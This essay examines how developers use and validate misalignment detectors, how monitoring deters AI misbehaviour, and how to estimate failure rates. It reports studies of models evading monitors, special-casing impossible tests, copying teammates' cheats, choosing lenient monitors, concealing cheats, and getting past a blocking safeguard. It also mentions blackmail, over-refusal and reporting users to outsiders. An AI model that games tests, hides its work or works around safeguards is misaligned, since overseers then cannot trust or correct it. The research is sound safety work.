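Suppose only 1% of candidates are aligned, and 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones pass a test. Of 10,000 candidates, 90 aligned models and 4,455 misaligned ones would pass, so a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to just 2%. If half the candidates are aligned and the pass rates are 95% and 20%, a pass raises that chance from 50% to 83%. A test is therefore most useful to a developer whose training already produces aligned models fairly often.

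If the developer also used the test as a penalty in training, misaligned models could learn to pass it, and *q* would rise toward *p*. When the two are equal, the formula gives *a*, and the developer learns nothing from a pass. Matt MacDermott makes this argument in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes his example, in which training methods produce an aligned model 10% of the time, and 90% of aligned models pass a test that 90% of misaligned models fail. Training against the test leaves the chance of alignment at about 10% if the test is easy to get around, whereas discarding every model that fails raises the chance to 50% for those that remain.

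Discarding models is expensive, though. Only 18% of MacDermott's candidates would pass, so a developer would have to train five or six models for each one it kept. A company that had spent months on a large model would be tempted to adjust it and test it again.

Testing many candidates does not weaken the test if each one comes from a new, independent training run. The first to pass is then as likely to be aligned as any other that passes. But the test does weaken when the developer adjusts a failed model and retests it. Suppose the adjustments never make a misaligned model aligned but give it a new 20% chance of passing each time. After up to five tries, 67% of misaligned models will have passed, along with practically all the aligned ones. If half the models were aligned to begin with, a model that passes has a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 83% when each model gets only one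 try. After ten tries the chance is 53%, and the test is almost worthless. Repeated adjustment has the same effect as a training penalty, but more slowly. It weakens the test even more if the developer learns which adjustments produce a pass and makes more of the same kind.

Anthropic measured how much repeated attempts could help a model get past one of its monitors. For its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, it took records of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably detected and had Mythos rewrite them to be harder to spot. After one rewrite, every hack still triggered enough flags to count as a severe issue. When Mythos could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it brought about 40% of the hacks below that threshold. Anthropic considers the 50-edit test unrealistically hard on the monitor because it does not train its models against that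 monitor.

### Using a flag to find the cause

Engineers who use a detector for diagnosis still change the model in response to its results, so they can end up training against it indirectly. Anthropic tries to limit this by treating its monitoring and alignment audits like the final test data in machine learning, which researchers keep separate from training data. When monitoring or an audit reveals a problem, engineers build a simple, separate evaluation that reproduces it and use that evaluation to test repairs. The training data for the repair comes from a third source that resembles neither the evaluation nor the monitoring and audits.

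One model refused too many requests about AI safety research. Engineers traced the refusals to an imbalance between training datasets, which had taught the model to react to certain features of a request's style. They fixed the problem by correcting the imbalance, without training the model on safety research requests. Other causes are harder to find. Fixing a tendency to resort to blackmail took several months, and Anthropic has left some problems alone, including models that report their users' wrongdoing to outsiders, because it had not studied the causes well enough.

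Anthropic sometimes penalizes the behavior that a detector found. After early internal use of Mythos revealed destructive shortcuts and attempts to gain extra access, the company added training tasks that provoked and penalized such behavior. It did not tune these tasks against its evaluations, and it gave no reward for completing them. In the example of the 16 attempts, the missed cheat scored higher than an honest failure only because it earned a point for passing the tests. Without that point, training would not have favored it.

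### How much to hold back

Some writers would keep every detector of bad reasoning out of training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned ones that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, calls training on such detectors "the most forbidden technique". He would train only on a model's final output, so that developers can still use its reasoning to detect misbehavior. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, also objects to training on judgments of outputs, since this rewards bad behavior that looks good.

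The strictest version is hard to apply because developers need some signal to train on. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, points out that all training rewards a stand-in for the behavior developers want, and thinks researchers should determine by experiment which stand-ins are safe to use. Nanda would be more comfortable training against a fixed detector than against one that researchers keep updating as the model changes, because they could probably build a new detector after training against a fixed one. Bronson Schoen replies that what matters is having a detector that played no part in training. If developers train directly on a model's internal activity and the bad behavior disappears, they may have no way left to tell whether the model has stopped the behavior or is hiding it.

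A compromise is to train on some detectors and hold others back. Cundy and Gleave recommend this, along with highly sensitive detectors and a strong penalty for drifting from the original model. The compromise works only if the held-back detectors fail in different ways from those used in training. Two monitors that run on the same language model with slightly different instructions will probably miss many of the same things, so a model that learns to evade one may also evade the other.

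*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favors using more detectors in training, provided they are strong and varied. Its best evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to plant hidden flaws in code. The model used its reasoning to devise subtler flaws when the monitor saw only the code, and to argue that the flaws were harmless when the monitor also read the reasoning. Its reasoning no longer helped when it had to get past both monitors. The essay also cites Kaufmann and colleagues, who found that training on the chain of thought makes it harder to monitor when the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the output. They predicted that rewards that do not conflict would not cause this problem, so rewarding readable reasoning may be safe even though penalizing a model for admitting a plan to cheat is not.

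The case for training on varied detectors is weaker than the case for holding some back. A combination of monitors that defeated Sonnet 3.7 may not defeat a much more capable model, as the rewriting test with Mythos suggests, and a developer who had trained on every detector would have no good way to find out. A developer who holds one back loses some training signal but can check whether the rest of the training worked.

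### Accidental exposure

A company can train on its detectors without meaning to. Anthropic's policy is to keep chains of thought out of its rewards, but a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to them in about 8% of Mythos's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved computer interfaces, office work, and some science and engineering. The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to keep secrets. Separately, the company had selected some of Mythos's training data using filters that could read chains of thought.

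Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward code in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. It also describes exposure in Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood, which studies how to keep control of AI systems, estimates that a process to catch such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. Inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would very likely have caught the later, larger error. If 8% of inputs contained a chain of thought, the chance that none of those 100 did would have been about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of catching the smaller error.

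Redwood contrasted these errors with OpenAI's apparent success in avoiding them, but OpenAI turned out to have made a similar mistake. It disclosed that graders had seen chains of thought in some of the training for its recent models, and offered evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Redwood also suspects that accidental exposure is not the main reason Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. Claude models sometimes think in their answers as well as in the separate space for reasoning, so training on the answers may also shape the reasoning.

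### OpenAI's August 2026 plan

After its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI made monitoring and alignment two of the four pillars of its response. The plan it published in August expands both. Its monitors now cover far more of its training and testing. They read the models' actions and any reasoning available to them, and use roughly 20% as much computing power as the models they watch. OpenAI is also improving the reward models that score its most capable models in training so that they better detect and discourage unsafe behavior, and it wants training to reduce behavior that exploits weaknesses in oversight.

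The two expansions need not conflict. If the reward models judge only what a model does, and the monitors play no part in the scores, OpenAI can train on one set of detectors and check the result with another. But the plan does not specify whether the reward models can read chains of thought. If they can, a model could learn to write reasoning that scores well and also doesn't set off the monitors. Even if they can't, rewards for outputs may still shape the reasoning, and staff who keep adjusting the rewards until the monitors stop raising alarms would select for the same kind of reasoning.

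OpenAI could check for direct exposure using a method Redwood proposes, which is to change the chain of thought in a sample of training records, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score changes. To check for the indirect kinds, it would need at least one detector that had influenced neither the rewards nor the people adjusting them. If the regular monitors raised fewer alarms after a change in training but that detector still found as many failures as before, the model would probably have learned to hide its failures.

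## How the risk of being detected deters

Deterrence discourages an actor from misbehaving, so it works earlier than training against a detector, which changes a model after the detector has flagged it. A shop's security camera cannot stop a theft, but some people who came to steal will see it and leave.

The risk of detection deters misbehavior only if the actor foresees that someone may detect it, expects a consequence, cares about that consequence, and can choose otherwise. The monitoring at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory could not deter the intruder because the staff hid it from him. A shop's camera deters few people if everyone knows that the owner never calls the police, and it has no effect on a customer who forgets to pay.

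### A game between a firm and its users

The 2002 model that Cavusoglu and colleagues built to find out when a firm should check its users' logs also covers the dishonest user's side of the decision. The firm and the user each choose what to do while anticipating the other's choice, which makes the model a game in the mathematical sense. It uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *λ* | share of users who are dishonest |
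| *ψ* | share of dishonest users who attack |
| *ρ* | share of users whose logs the firm checks |
| *c* | cost of one check |
| *d* | average damage from an attack |
| *α* | chance that a check on an attacker finds the attack |
| *φ* | share of the damage that the firm recovers if it finds the attack |
| *μ* | what an attack is worth to the attacker |
| *β* + *γd* | the attacker's penalty if found: a fixed part, plus a part that grows with the damage |

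Checking an attacker's logs recovers *αφd* on average. The firm doesn't know who is attacking, and the chance that any given user is doing so is *λψ*. A check is therefore worth its cost when *λψαφd* is greater than *c*, which is the same as

*λψ* > *C*, where *C* = *c* / (*αφd*).

An attack is worthwhile when the gain is greater than the expected penalty *ρα*(*β* + *γd*), or

*ρ* < *G*, where *G* = *μ* / (*α*(*β* + *γd*)).

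*C* is the cost of a check divided by the loss it can recover, and *G* is the attacker's gain divided by the penalty he would expect if the firm were sure to check him. Suppose *C* is 0.05, *G* is 0.7 and 20% of users are dishonest.

If nobody attacked, the firm would stop checking, which would make attacking worthwhile. If every dishonest user attacked, the firm would check everyone, and attacking would no longer be worthwhile. The only stable outcome is in between, at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own behavior alone. The firm must be indifferent between checking and not checking, so *λψ* = *C*, and *ψ* is 0.05 / 0.2, or 25%. Dishonest users must also be indifferent between attacking and not attacking, so the firm checks a share *G* of all users, or 70%.

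In this equilibrium, each side's behavior depends on the other side's costs. If the penalty doubled, *G* would fall to 0.35 and the firm would check only 35% of users, but 25% of the dishonest ones would still attack.

Now the firm installs a detector with sensitivity *s* and a false-alarm rate *f* of 5%, so it can check flagged users more often than the rest. By the earlier formula for the share of alarms that are real, the chance that a flagged user is an attacker is

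*sλψ* / (*sλψ* + *f*(1 − *λψ*)).

With a sensitivity of 90%, the firm can leave unflagged users alone. If it checks 78% of the flagged ones, an attacker has a 0.9 × 0.78 = 70% chance of a check, just enough to cancel the advantage of attacking. The firm is willing to check flagged users as long as at least 5% of them are attackers. Setting the formula above equal to *C* gives

*λψ* = *fC* / (*s*(1 − *C*) + *fC*) = 0.0025 / 0.8575, or about 0.3%.

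Since a fifth of users are dishonest, about 1.5% of the dishonest users attack. The detector has nearly eliminated attacks without blocking any.

With a sensitivity of 60%, the firm could check every flagged user and an attacker would still face only a 60% chance of a check, so attacking would pay. To reach 70%, the firm must also check a quarter of the unflagged users. It is willing to do that only if at least 5% of them are attackers, which requires

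*λψ* = (1 − *f*)*C* / ((1 − *s*)(1 − *C*) + (1 − *f*)*C*) = 0.0475 / 0.4275, or about 11%.

About 56% of dishonest users now attack, more than twice as many as with no detector.

### Why a weak detector can be worse than none

Suppose the firm has 1,000 users, each attack does 100 in damage, and checking an attacker recovers 50 on average. A check then costs 2.50.

| | No detector | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 90% |
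|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 50 | 111 | 3 |
| Users checked | 700 | 333 | 41 |
| Chance that the firm checks an attacker | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Firm's total loss | 5,000 | 8,056 | 292 |

An attacker runs the same risk in all three cases, but the cases differ in how common attacks must be before the firm will impose that risk. When the detector doesn't flag a user, the user looks safer and the firm has less reason to check. The weak detector misses four attacks in ten, so dishonest users exploit the reduced checking until attackers are common enough among unflagged users to make checking them worthwhile again. The firm runs less than half as many checks, but its losses outweigh the savings.

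In a later version of the model, Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2005), in *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, found that a detector benefits the firm only if its sensitivity is above a critical value, which depends on the hacker's benefits and costs. They attribute the benefit to deterrence, since the firm finds the same share of attacks either way. In the example, the critical value is *G*, or 70%. When the sensitivity is 69%, the share of dishonest users who attack is also 69%, but it falls to 2% when the sensitivity is 71%. Raising the sensitivity from 60% to 69% would make matters worse.

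Cavusoglu and colleagues also show that a detector never leaves the firm worse off if the firm configures it optimally for the hackers it faces. The firm in the example could get past the critical value by accepting more false alarms. On the curve that Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu use to relate sensitivity to false alarms, a detector with 60% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate could be reset to about 71% sensitivity and a false alarm rate of about 13%. Only about 5% of dishonest users would then attack.

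The weak detector would also be useful to a firm that could commit to a schedule of checks. If the firm announced that it would check every flagged user and 28% of the others, whatever it expected to find, an attacker would face a 71% chance of being checked. No dishonest user would attack, and the checks would cost about 790. Without a detector, checking 71% of users at random would cost 1,775. The promise would be hard to keep, because if it works, the checks never find anything and look like a waste of money.

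Real attackers would not respond as sharply as these figures suggest. In the model, attackers know the detector's sensitivity and the firm's costs, but most real attackers have to guess. A heavier penalty can also make up for a lower chance of being caught in the model, because only the product of the two matters. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026), which applies theories of crime to AI models, reports that research on people finds the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment. This makes it even riskier to rely on a detector that misses a lot.

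### Nuclear safeguards

Unlike the firm, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out scheduled inspections whether or not it suspects anything. It inspects civilian nuclear plants to verify that governments are not secretly using nuclear material for weapons. Its inspectors have no power to stop a government from removing plutonium from its own plant. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)* sets out what a state's safeguards agreement should contain. Paragraph 28 gives the inspectors' objective as the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection".

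The inspectors work mainly like auditors. The state keeps accounts of the nuclear material that enters and leaves each area of a plant, and the IAEA verifies them and reports how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. Seals and cameras supplement the accounts. If the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted, its governing board may report the state to the United Nations Security Council, even without proof of a diversion. The board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

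The IAEA expresses its technical objectives as a quantity, a time and a probability. The "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material a country would need for one bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. Roberts explains in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work if Nuclear Power Grows* that the timeliness goal is to detect the loss of that amount within the minimum time needed to turn it into a weapon. Timely detection matters for deterrence because a country that already has a bomb has less to fear from exposure. But the agency did not have the resources to meet the goal at every one of the hundreds of facilities, and many of them were very low risk. It was therefore moving toward assessing each state as a whole.

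Roberts finds "scant evidence" that the IAEA has prevented a diversion in time. Deterrence failed for different reasons in two well-known cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons program alongside the declared facilities that the IAEA had been visiting. Iraq had reason to expect detection at the declared sites, so it did most of the work elsewhere. Detection worked in North Korea, where the agency's samples in 1992 contradicted the government's account of the plutonium it had produced. The agency's board reported the discrepancy to the Security Council the following year, but the consequences were not severe enough to change the government's mind, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

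The record shows failures like these but not how many diversions safeguards have deterred, because a government that considered cheating and decided against it leaves no trace. The IAEA itself has described deterrence as relevant in very few cases, if any, and puts more weight on assurance. If a country's neighbors trust that it has no weapons program, they have less reason to start their own. In the game, a detector that finds nothing can lower *μ*, the value of cheating, for everyone who sees the result. An article published by the IAEA also reports a complaint that treating detection and deterrence as the overriding objectives plays down the state's basic promise, on which the whole agreement rests.

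### Certificate Transparency

When a browser connects to a website, the site proves its identity with a certificate. A certification authority, usually a private company, issues certificates after checking that the applicant controls the site. If an authority skips the check, a criminal may be able to impersonate a bank. In 2011 somebody hacked the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. According to *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), by the internet company Cloudflare, the attack led to *Certificate Transparency*, a set of public logs in which anyone can look up the certificates that authorities have issued. The technical standard is RFC 6962, which RFC 9162 revised in 2021.

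The logs record certificates without checking whether they are legitimate. Their purpose is to let the owner of a website find a fraudulent one afterwards. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two logs have recorded it, so an authority that wants its certificates to work in those browsers has to publish them. This rule partly prevents secret certificates, but whoever reads the logs still has to detect the wrongly issued ones.

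Certification authorities are good candidates for deterrence because they know about the logs, can improve their checks, and could lose their business if browser makers stopped trusting their certificates. In 2015 Google found certificates in the logs that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued for Google's own domains without permission. Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates. After more violations emerged in 2017, browser makers phased out trust in Symantec's certificates, and Symantec sold the business. Cloudflare has reported that Chrome and Mozilla would stop trusting new certificates from another authority, Entrust, after November 2024 because of concerns about whether it met security standards. Entrust arranged to supply its customers with a competitor's certificates.

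These sanctions depend on somebody noticing the violation. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates without Cloudflare's permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's service for translating website names into numerical addresses. All 12 were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

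Cloudflare operates one of the logs and sells customers a service that alerts them to wrongly issued certificates. Its own system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. The system also filtered alerts so little that staff could not keep up, so the company had not turned them on for all its domains. Outsiders spotted the certificates, but staff misjudged two reports sent through the company's program for security researchers and began investigating only after a third appeared on a public mailing list. In *Incident Report* (2025), a thread on Mozilla's dev-security-policy list, a Cloudflare engineer confirmed on the day of that post that Fina did not have permission to issue the certificates. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina by default, began blocking them that evening, and by the next morning Fina had revoked the last three that were still valid.

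Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its systems. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether the logs deter deliberate fraud, since Fina does not seem to have considered the risk of exposure. That risk could still have made it more careful, but for 18 months almost nobody checked the logs, even though they held a complete record. In the game's terms, *s* was 100% and *ρ* was close to zero. Cloudflare also calls the discovery lucky, because most programs that use its address service do not require a certificate to be logged. An authority planning to deceive those programs could have kept its certificates out of the logs.

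### Deterring the users and makers of AI

For many people who misuse AI models, the most likely penalty is a ban. Someone who can open another account in five minutes loses little from a ban, so *G* may be greater than 1. When it is, every dishonest user in the game attacks, even if the firm catches all of them. Monitoring can still help the firm respond, but to deter such users the firm would have to make bans harder to evade, for example by verifying users' identities. Someone who uses an employer's account under their own name has much more to lose and is probably easier to deter.

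AI companies meet the conditions for deterrence about as well as certification authorities do, because they employ people to read the rules and have income to lose. But outsiders can look up a certificate in a public log, while most of the evidence of how a company trained or monitored a model is in its own systems. If a regulator punishes a company for every failure that it finds and reports itself, the company has a reason to look less hard. Penalties for failures that it hid, or that outside testers found first, do not create this incentive.

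### Telling a model that it is being monitored

It is less clear what could deter a language model. It loses nothing from a fine, and in most uses it will not remember the conversation afterwards. But it may have learned from training to act differently when someone is watching, and researchers can test for this without settling whether it cares about anything.

The usual experiment gives a coding agent an impossible task. One of the tests visible to the agent contradicts the specification, so a correct program fails it. The agent can pass by special-casing, which means adding code that returns the wrong answer this one test expects. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same 60 tasks of this kind several times, adding a different sentence to its instructions each time.

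| What the added sentence told the model | Cheats in 60 tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

None of the sentences made the model noticeably worse at ordinary tasks. The notices about monitoring clearly reduced cheating, but the sentence that worked best did not mention monitoring. A notice that a reviewer will look for cheating also indicates that the developer regards special-casing as cheating, which may not be obvious when the task is to pass the tests. The notices may therefore work partly as instructions. The sentence "This session is recorded" is harder to explain this way, because it does not mention cheating.

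Ozer and Nti ran a similar test on several companies' models. They told some agents that a human auditor would review every change the agents made to a file. In the preregistered analysis, which covered five models and 600 attempts, the notice reduced cheating by an amount that could have been due to chance. The effect varied widely between models, including two that the researchers added later.

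| Model | Cheating without the notice | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 95% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek and Qwen understood the notice. When they cheated, both were much more likely to mention possible detection if they had received the notice, and Qwen did so in 62% of cases compared with 17% without it. In one attempt, Qwen edited a faulty test against its instructions after reasoning that a human auditor would understand why, so it expected to be detected but not blamed. In hypothetical dilemmas, these two models had also been the most likely to give fear of being caught as a reason for refusing to cheat, so a model's statements about deterrence are a poor guide to whether a notice will deter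 it.

A clear rule did better here too. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test and that reporting the conflict is acceptable, no model cheated in any of 280 attempts. Developers should therefore use instructions to settle the conflicts they can foresee and monitoring to catch the rest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on more than a third of Ghosh's 60 tasks but never on Ozer and Nti's. Ozer and Nti used simpler tasks, told the agents to follow the specification and forbade them to edit the tests. Cheating rates evidently depend heavily on such details, so developers should not expect a notice to have the same effect in a different system.

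*Propensities Please* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of monitoring, because it compares a model's behavior under two messages about whether the monitor is working. In one setting, the model cheated in 3% of attempts when told that the monitor was active and in 39% when told that it was down. After further training on synthetic documents, these rates rose to 32% and 100%, so the message that the monitor was active still reduced cheating but no longer kept it rare. In another setting, a model that seemed to doubt that the monitor was really down never cheated. This suggests that a developer may be able to deter cheating by leaving a model unsure whether it is being monitored.

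None of these notices threatened a consequence, so they test only whether a model responds to the chance of being seen. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) varied the consequence as well in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* They set up 12 models as purchasing assistants for a simulated company that was required by regulation to buy from environmentally certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for an order that an uncertified supplier would fill for $2,800.

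Google's Gemini 3 Flash recommended a certified supplier every time when the regulation was worded as a command with no mention of a fine. This fell to 34% when the prompt described an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine, and returned to 100% with a likely audit and a $7,200 fine. The smaller fine equals the saving from breaking the rule, so breaking it is cheaper on average unless an audit is certain. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centers by the economists Gneezy and Rustichini, in which parents picked up their children late more often after the centers introduced a fine, because they took it as a price. Several other models also complied less when told of a small and unlikely fine, though some followed the rule regardless.

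Of these experiments, this one gives the best evidence that a model can respond to a threatened penalty. But the penalty would fall on the company, and the model was weighing it on the company's behalf. A threat to the company will not deter a model pursuing an aim the company does not share.

### When agents see a teammate caught

Punishing one person can deter others who hear about it, and something similar happened with the purchasing assistants. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast went from following the regulation 8% of the time to 92% when told that another company had been fined. If this effect were general, developers could control a large team of agents by catching a few and telling the rest.

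Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that deterrence through the risk of detection can fail badly. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. The instructions forbade special-casing and told any agent that could not complete the task to stop and explain why. Agents in a team could open a file showing their teammates' programs, which in most experiments were labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

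Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated too. Most agents still copied a cheat labeled "rejected". In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the programs and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file (34%) went on to cheat. In another, Vaid added a line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalized, and copying fell from 96% to 68%.

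Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat shows an agent what the system permits, and any cheat that works shows it how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. Rejecting a cheat removes the sign that it is permitted, but agents can still see how it works. The automatic labels would also be expected to deter little, because an honest program failed the faulty test and was labelled "rejected" too, so an agent lost nothing by cheating. To deter, a rejection would have to leave an agent that cheated worse off than one that failed honestly. The line about the penalty did threaten something worse, but about two thirds of the agents still copied the cheat.

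Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When the file contained an unlabeled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. A message in the team's chat that named the faulty test and the rule cut that number to 18. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Three rounds after the planted agent first cheated, 30% of the agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

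The results vary by model, as they did with the monitoring notices. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents can also find one themselves. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems. They had solved 37 correctly when one agent discovered a flaw in the automatic grader. The method for exploiting it spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the remaining 34 accepted.

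A developer who catches an agent cheating should therefore be careful about who sees the evidence. Engineers need to see exactly what the agent did, but other agents may learn the cheat if a shared file shows them the rejected program. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops cheating from spreading. Telling agents that a teammate was caught, without showing them its program, might keep some of the deterrent effect, but Vaid did not test this.

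### Displacement and concealment

If a detector raises fewer alarms after people or models learn about it, they may be misbehaving less. They may instead have moved the misbehavior somewhere the detector does not cover (displacement) or found a way to continue in the same place without setting it off (concealment). Iraq's secret facilities were a case of displacement, as was the Berkeley intruder's search for other routes after the contractor in Virginia tightened access to its modems. Alarms fall in all three cases, so telling them apart requires a measurement that does not depend on the detector.

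Ghosh's experiment used impossible tasks, so any program that passed must have cheated, however innocent it looked. The drop from 22 cheats to 8 therefore cannot be the result of better hiding. To test whether the model would move its cheating to where it expected not to be recorded, Ghosh gave Sonnet 5.5 a second way to run commands and falsely described it as unrecorded. None of the four remaining cheats in this test went through it, but that is a small sample. Even if the model had been moving half its cheats to the unrecorded route, there would have been a one in 16 chance of seeing none there.

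Other evidence suggests that displacement is a real possibility. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models could choose who would monitor them, and most of those that turned monitoring on picked the most lenient monitor available. The reasons they gave did not match this pattern. A developer who lets agents choose between several tools or reviewers should therefore assume that they will choose the least strict one most often.

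Not mentioning a cheat is a mild form of concealment, and asking the model what it did may be enough to end it. In Ghosh's runs with no added sentence and those with the notice about an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did not mention any of their 52 cheats while they worked. When the harness then prompted them for a final report on what they had changed and why, they disclosed every one. Ozer and Nti found Gemini 3.6 Flash less forthcoming. It did not clearly explain the conflict in any of the 120 attempts in which it cheated, and its reports often described the program as following the specification.

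An operator can test whether announcing detectors reduces misbehavior, or only moves or hides it, by keeping at least one other detector secret. If alarms from both the announced and secret detectors fall after the announcement, the actor is probably misbehaving less. If only alarms from the announced detectors fall, the actor has probably moved the misbehavior or made it harder to see. The secret detector does not deter anyone by itself, and it stops being useful for this test once the actor learns what it covers.

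## Estimating how often failures happen

Comparing announced and secret detectors can show an operator whether misbehavior has fallen, but not how common it is, which the operator also needs to know when choosing a defense. A defense often has much the same drawbacks whether failures are common or rare, but its benefit depends on how many failures there are to stop.

The partial defense in the earlier example saves an average of 40 per failure, and its wrong blocks cost an average of 0.01 for every task. The company therefore breaks even when one task in 4,000 fails, a base rate of 0.025%, compared with the 0.1% assumed in the example. If the rate were 0.01%, the company would save 40 a month but lose 100 to wrong blocks.

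A company that doesn't know how often failures happen would probably learn more from a detector that lets everything through than from installing a defense and counting what it blocks.

### How blocking distorts the count

Suppose an agent tries to delete 3,000 old files and a monitor flags the command. If the command runs, the user will eventually find out whether anyone needed the files. If the monitor blocks it, a reviewer can only guess from the log, with no outcome to check the guess against. Complaints about wrong blocks help a little, though many users will delete the files themselves and say nothing. The company can still count missed failures that cause visible harm, but it can't tell how many of its blocks were right.

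Blocking can also change what an agent does next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of Auto-review, a safeguard in the company's coding tool, Codex. Auto-review uses a second model to check certain commands and block those it judges unsafe. Each run began just after a block. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, Sol exploited a gap in Auto-review's configuration. Astra never tried to get around the block. Attempts like Sol's can make a log of blocks show too many failures or too few, since an agent that retries three times could add three entries for a single failure, and an agent that gets past a monitor may leave no entry.

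Letting a random 5% of flagged tasks run, the compromise described earlier, would give the company some outcomes to check its guesses against. But the detector in that example flags about 108 tasks a month, so the company would get only about 65 outcomes a year.

### From flags to failures

A detector that blocks nothing preserves the outcomes, but its flags still include false alarms and leave out the failures it missed. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for both errors in 1978, in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test*, which deals with medical tests. Let *v* be the share of all events that the detector flags. Those flags are either real failures or false alarms, so with sensitivity *s*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*,

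*v* = *sb* + *f*(1 − *b*).

Solving for the base rate gives

*b* = (*v* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Suppose a detector flags 0.6% of all sessions, and that it flags 80% of sessions with a failure and 0.5% of sessions without one. The failure rate is then (0.6 − 0.5) / (80 − 0.5), or about 0.13%. In 100,000 sessions, the detector would raise 600 flags and catch about 100 of the roughly 126 failures, so about a sixth of its flags would be real.

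The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, as these estimates for the same 0.6% of flags show:

| False-alarm rate | Base rate if sensitivity is 80% | Base rate if sensitivity is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.25% | 0.51% |
| 0.5% | 0.13% | 0.25% |
| 0.6% | 0 | 0 |

Halving the sensitivity doubles the estimate, but raising the false-alarm rate by a tenth of a percentage point can reduce it to zero. At a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, the formula gives a negative number, a sign that the assumed rate is too high or that chance has distorted the count. The company in the worked example would want the partial defense at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% but not at 0.59%.

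Measuring a false-alarm rate that precisely is expensive. To pin down a rate of 0.5% to within 0.05 percentage points, the company would need about 76,000 sessions that it knew to be harmless. It is much cheaper to have people check a random sample of the flags. If they read 300 of the 600 and find 50 real failures, the base rate is

0.6% × (50 / 300) / 0.8 = 0.125%,

with a margin of error from about 0.09% to 0.16%. The whole range is above the break-even rate of 0.025%, so the company can choose the defense after reading 300 transcripts. If the detector's sensitivity is really lower than 80%, the true base rate is higher and the choice is the same.

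Sensitivity is harder to measure because it depends on the failures the detector missed. OpenAI tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. Recorded incidents are the ones somebody noticed, so they probably include too few of the subtle failures a monitor would miss. Sensitivity measured on them is likely to be too high, which would make the estimated base rate too low.

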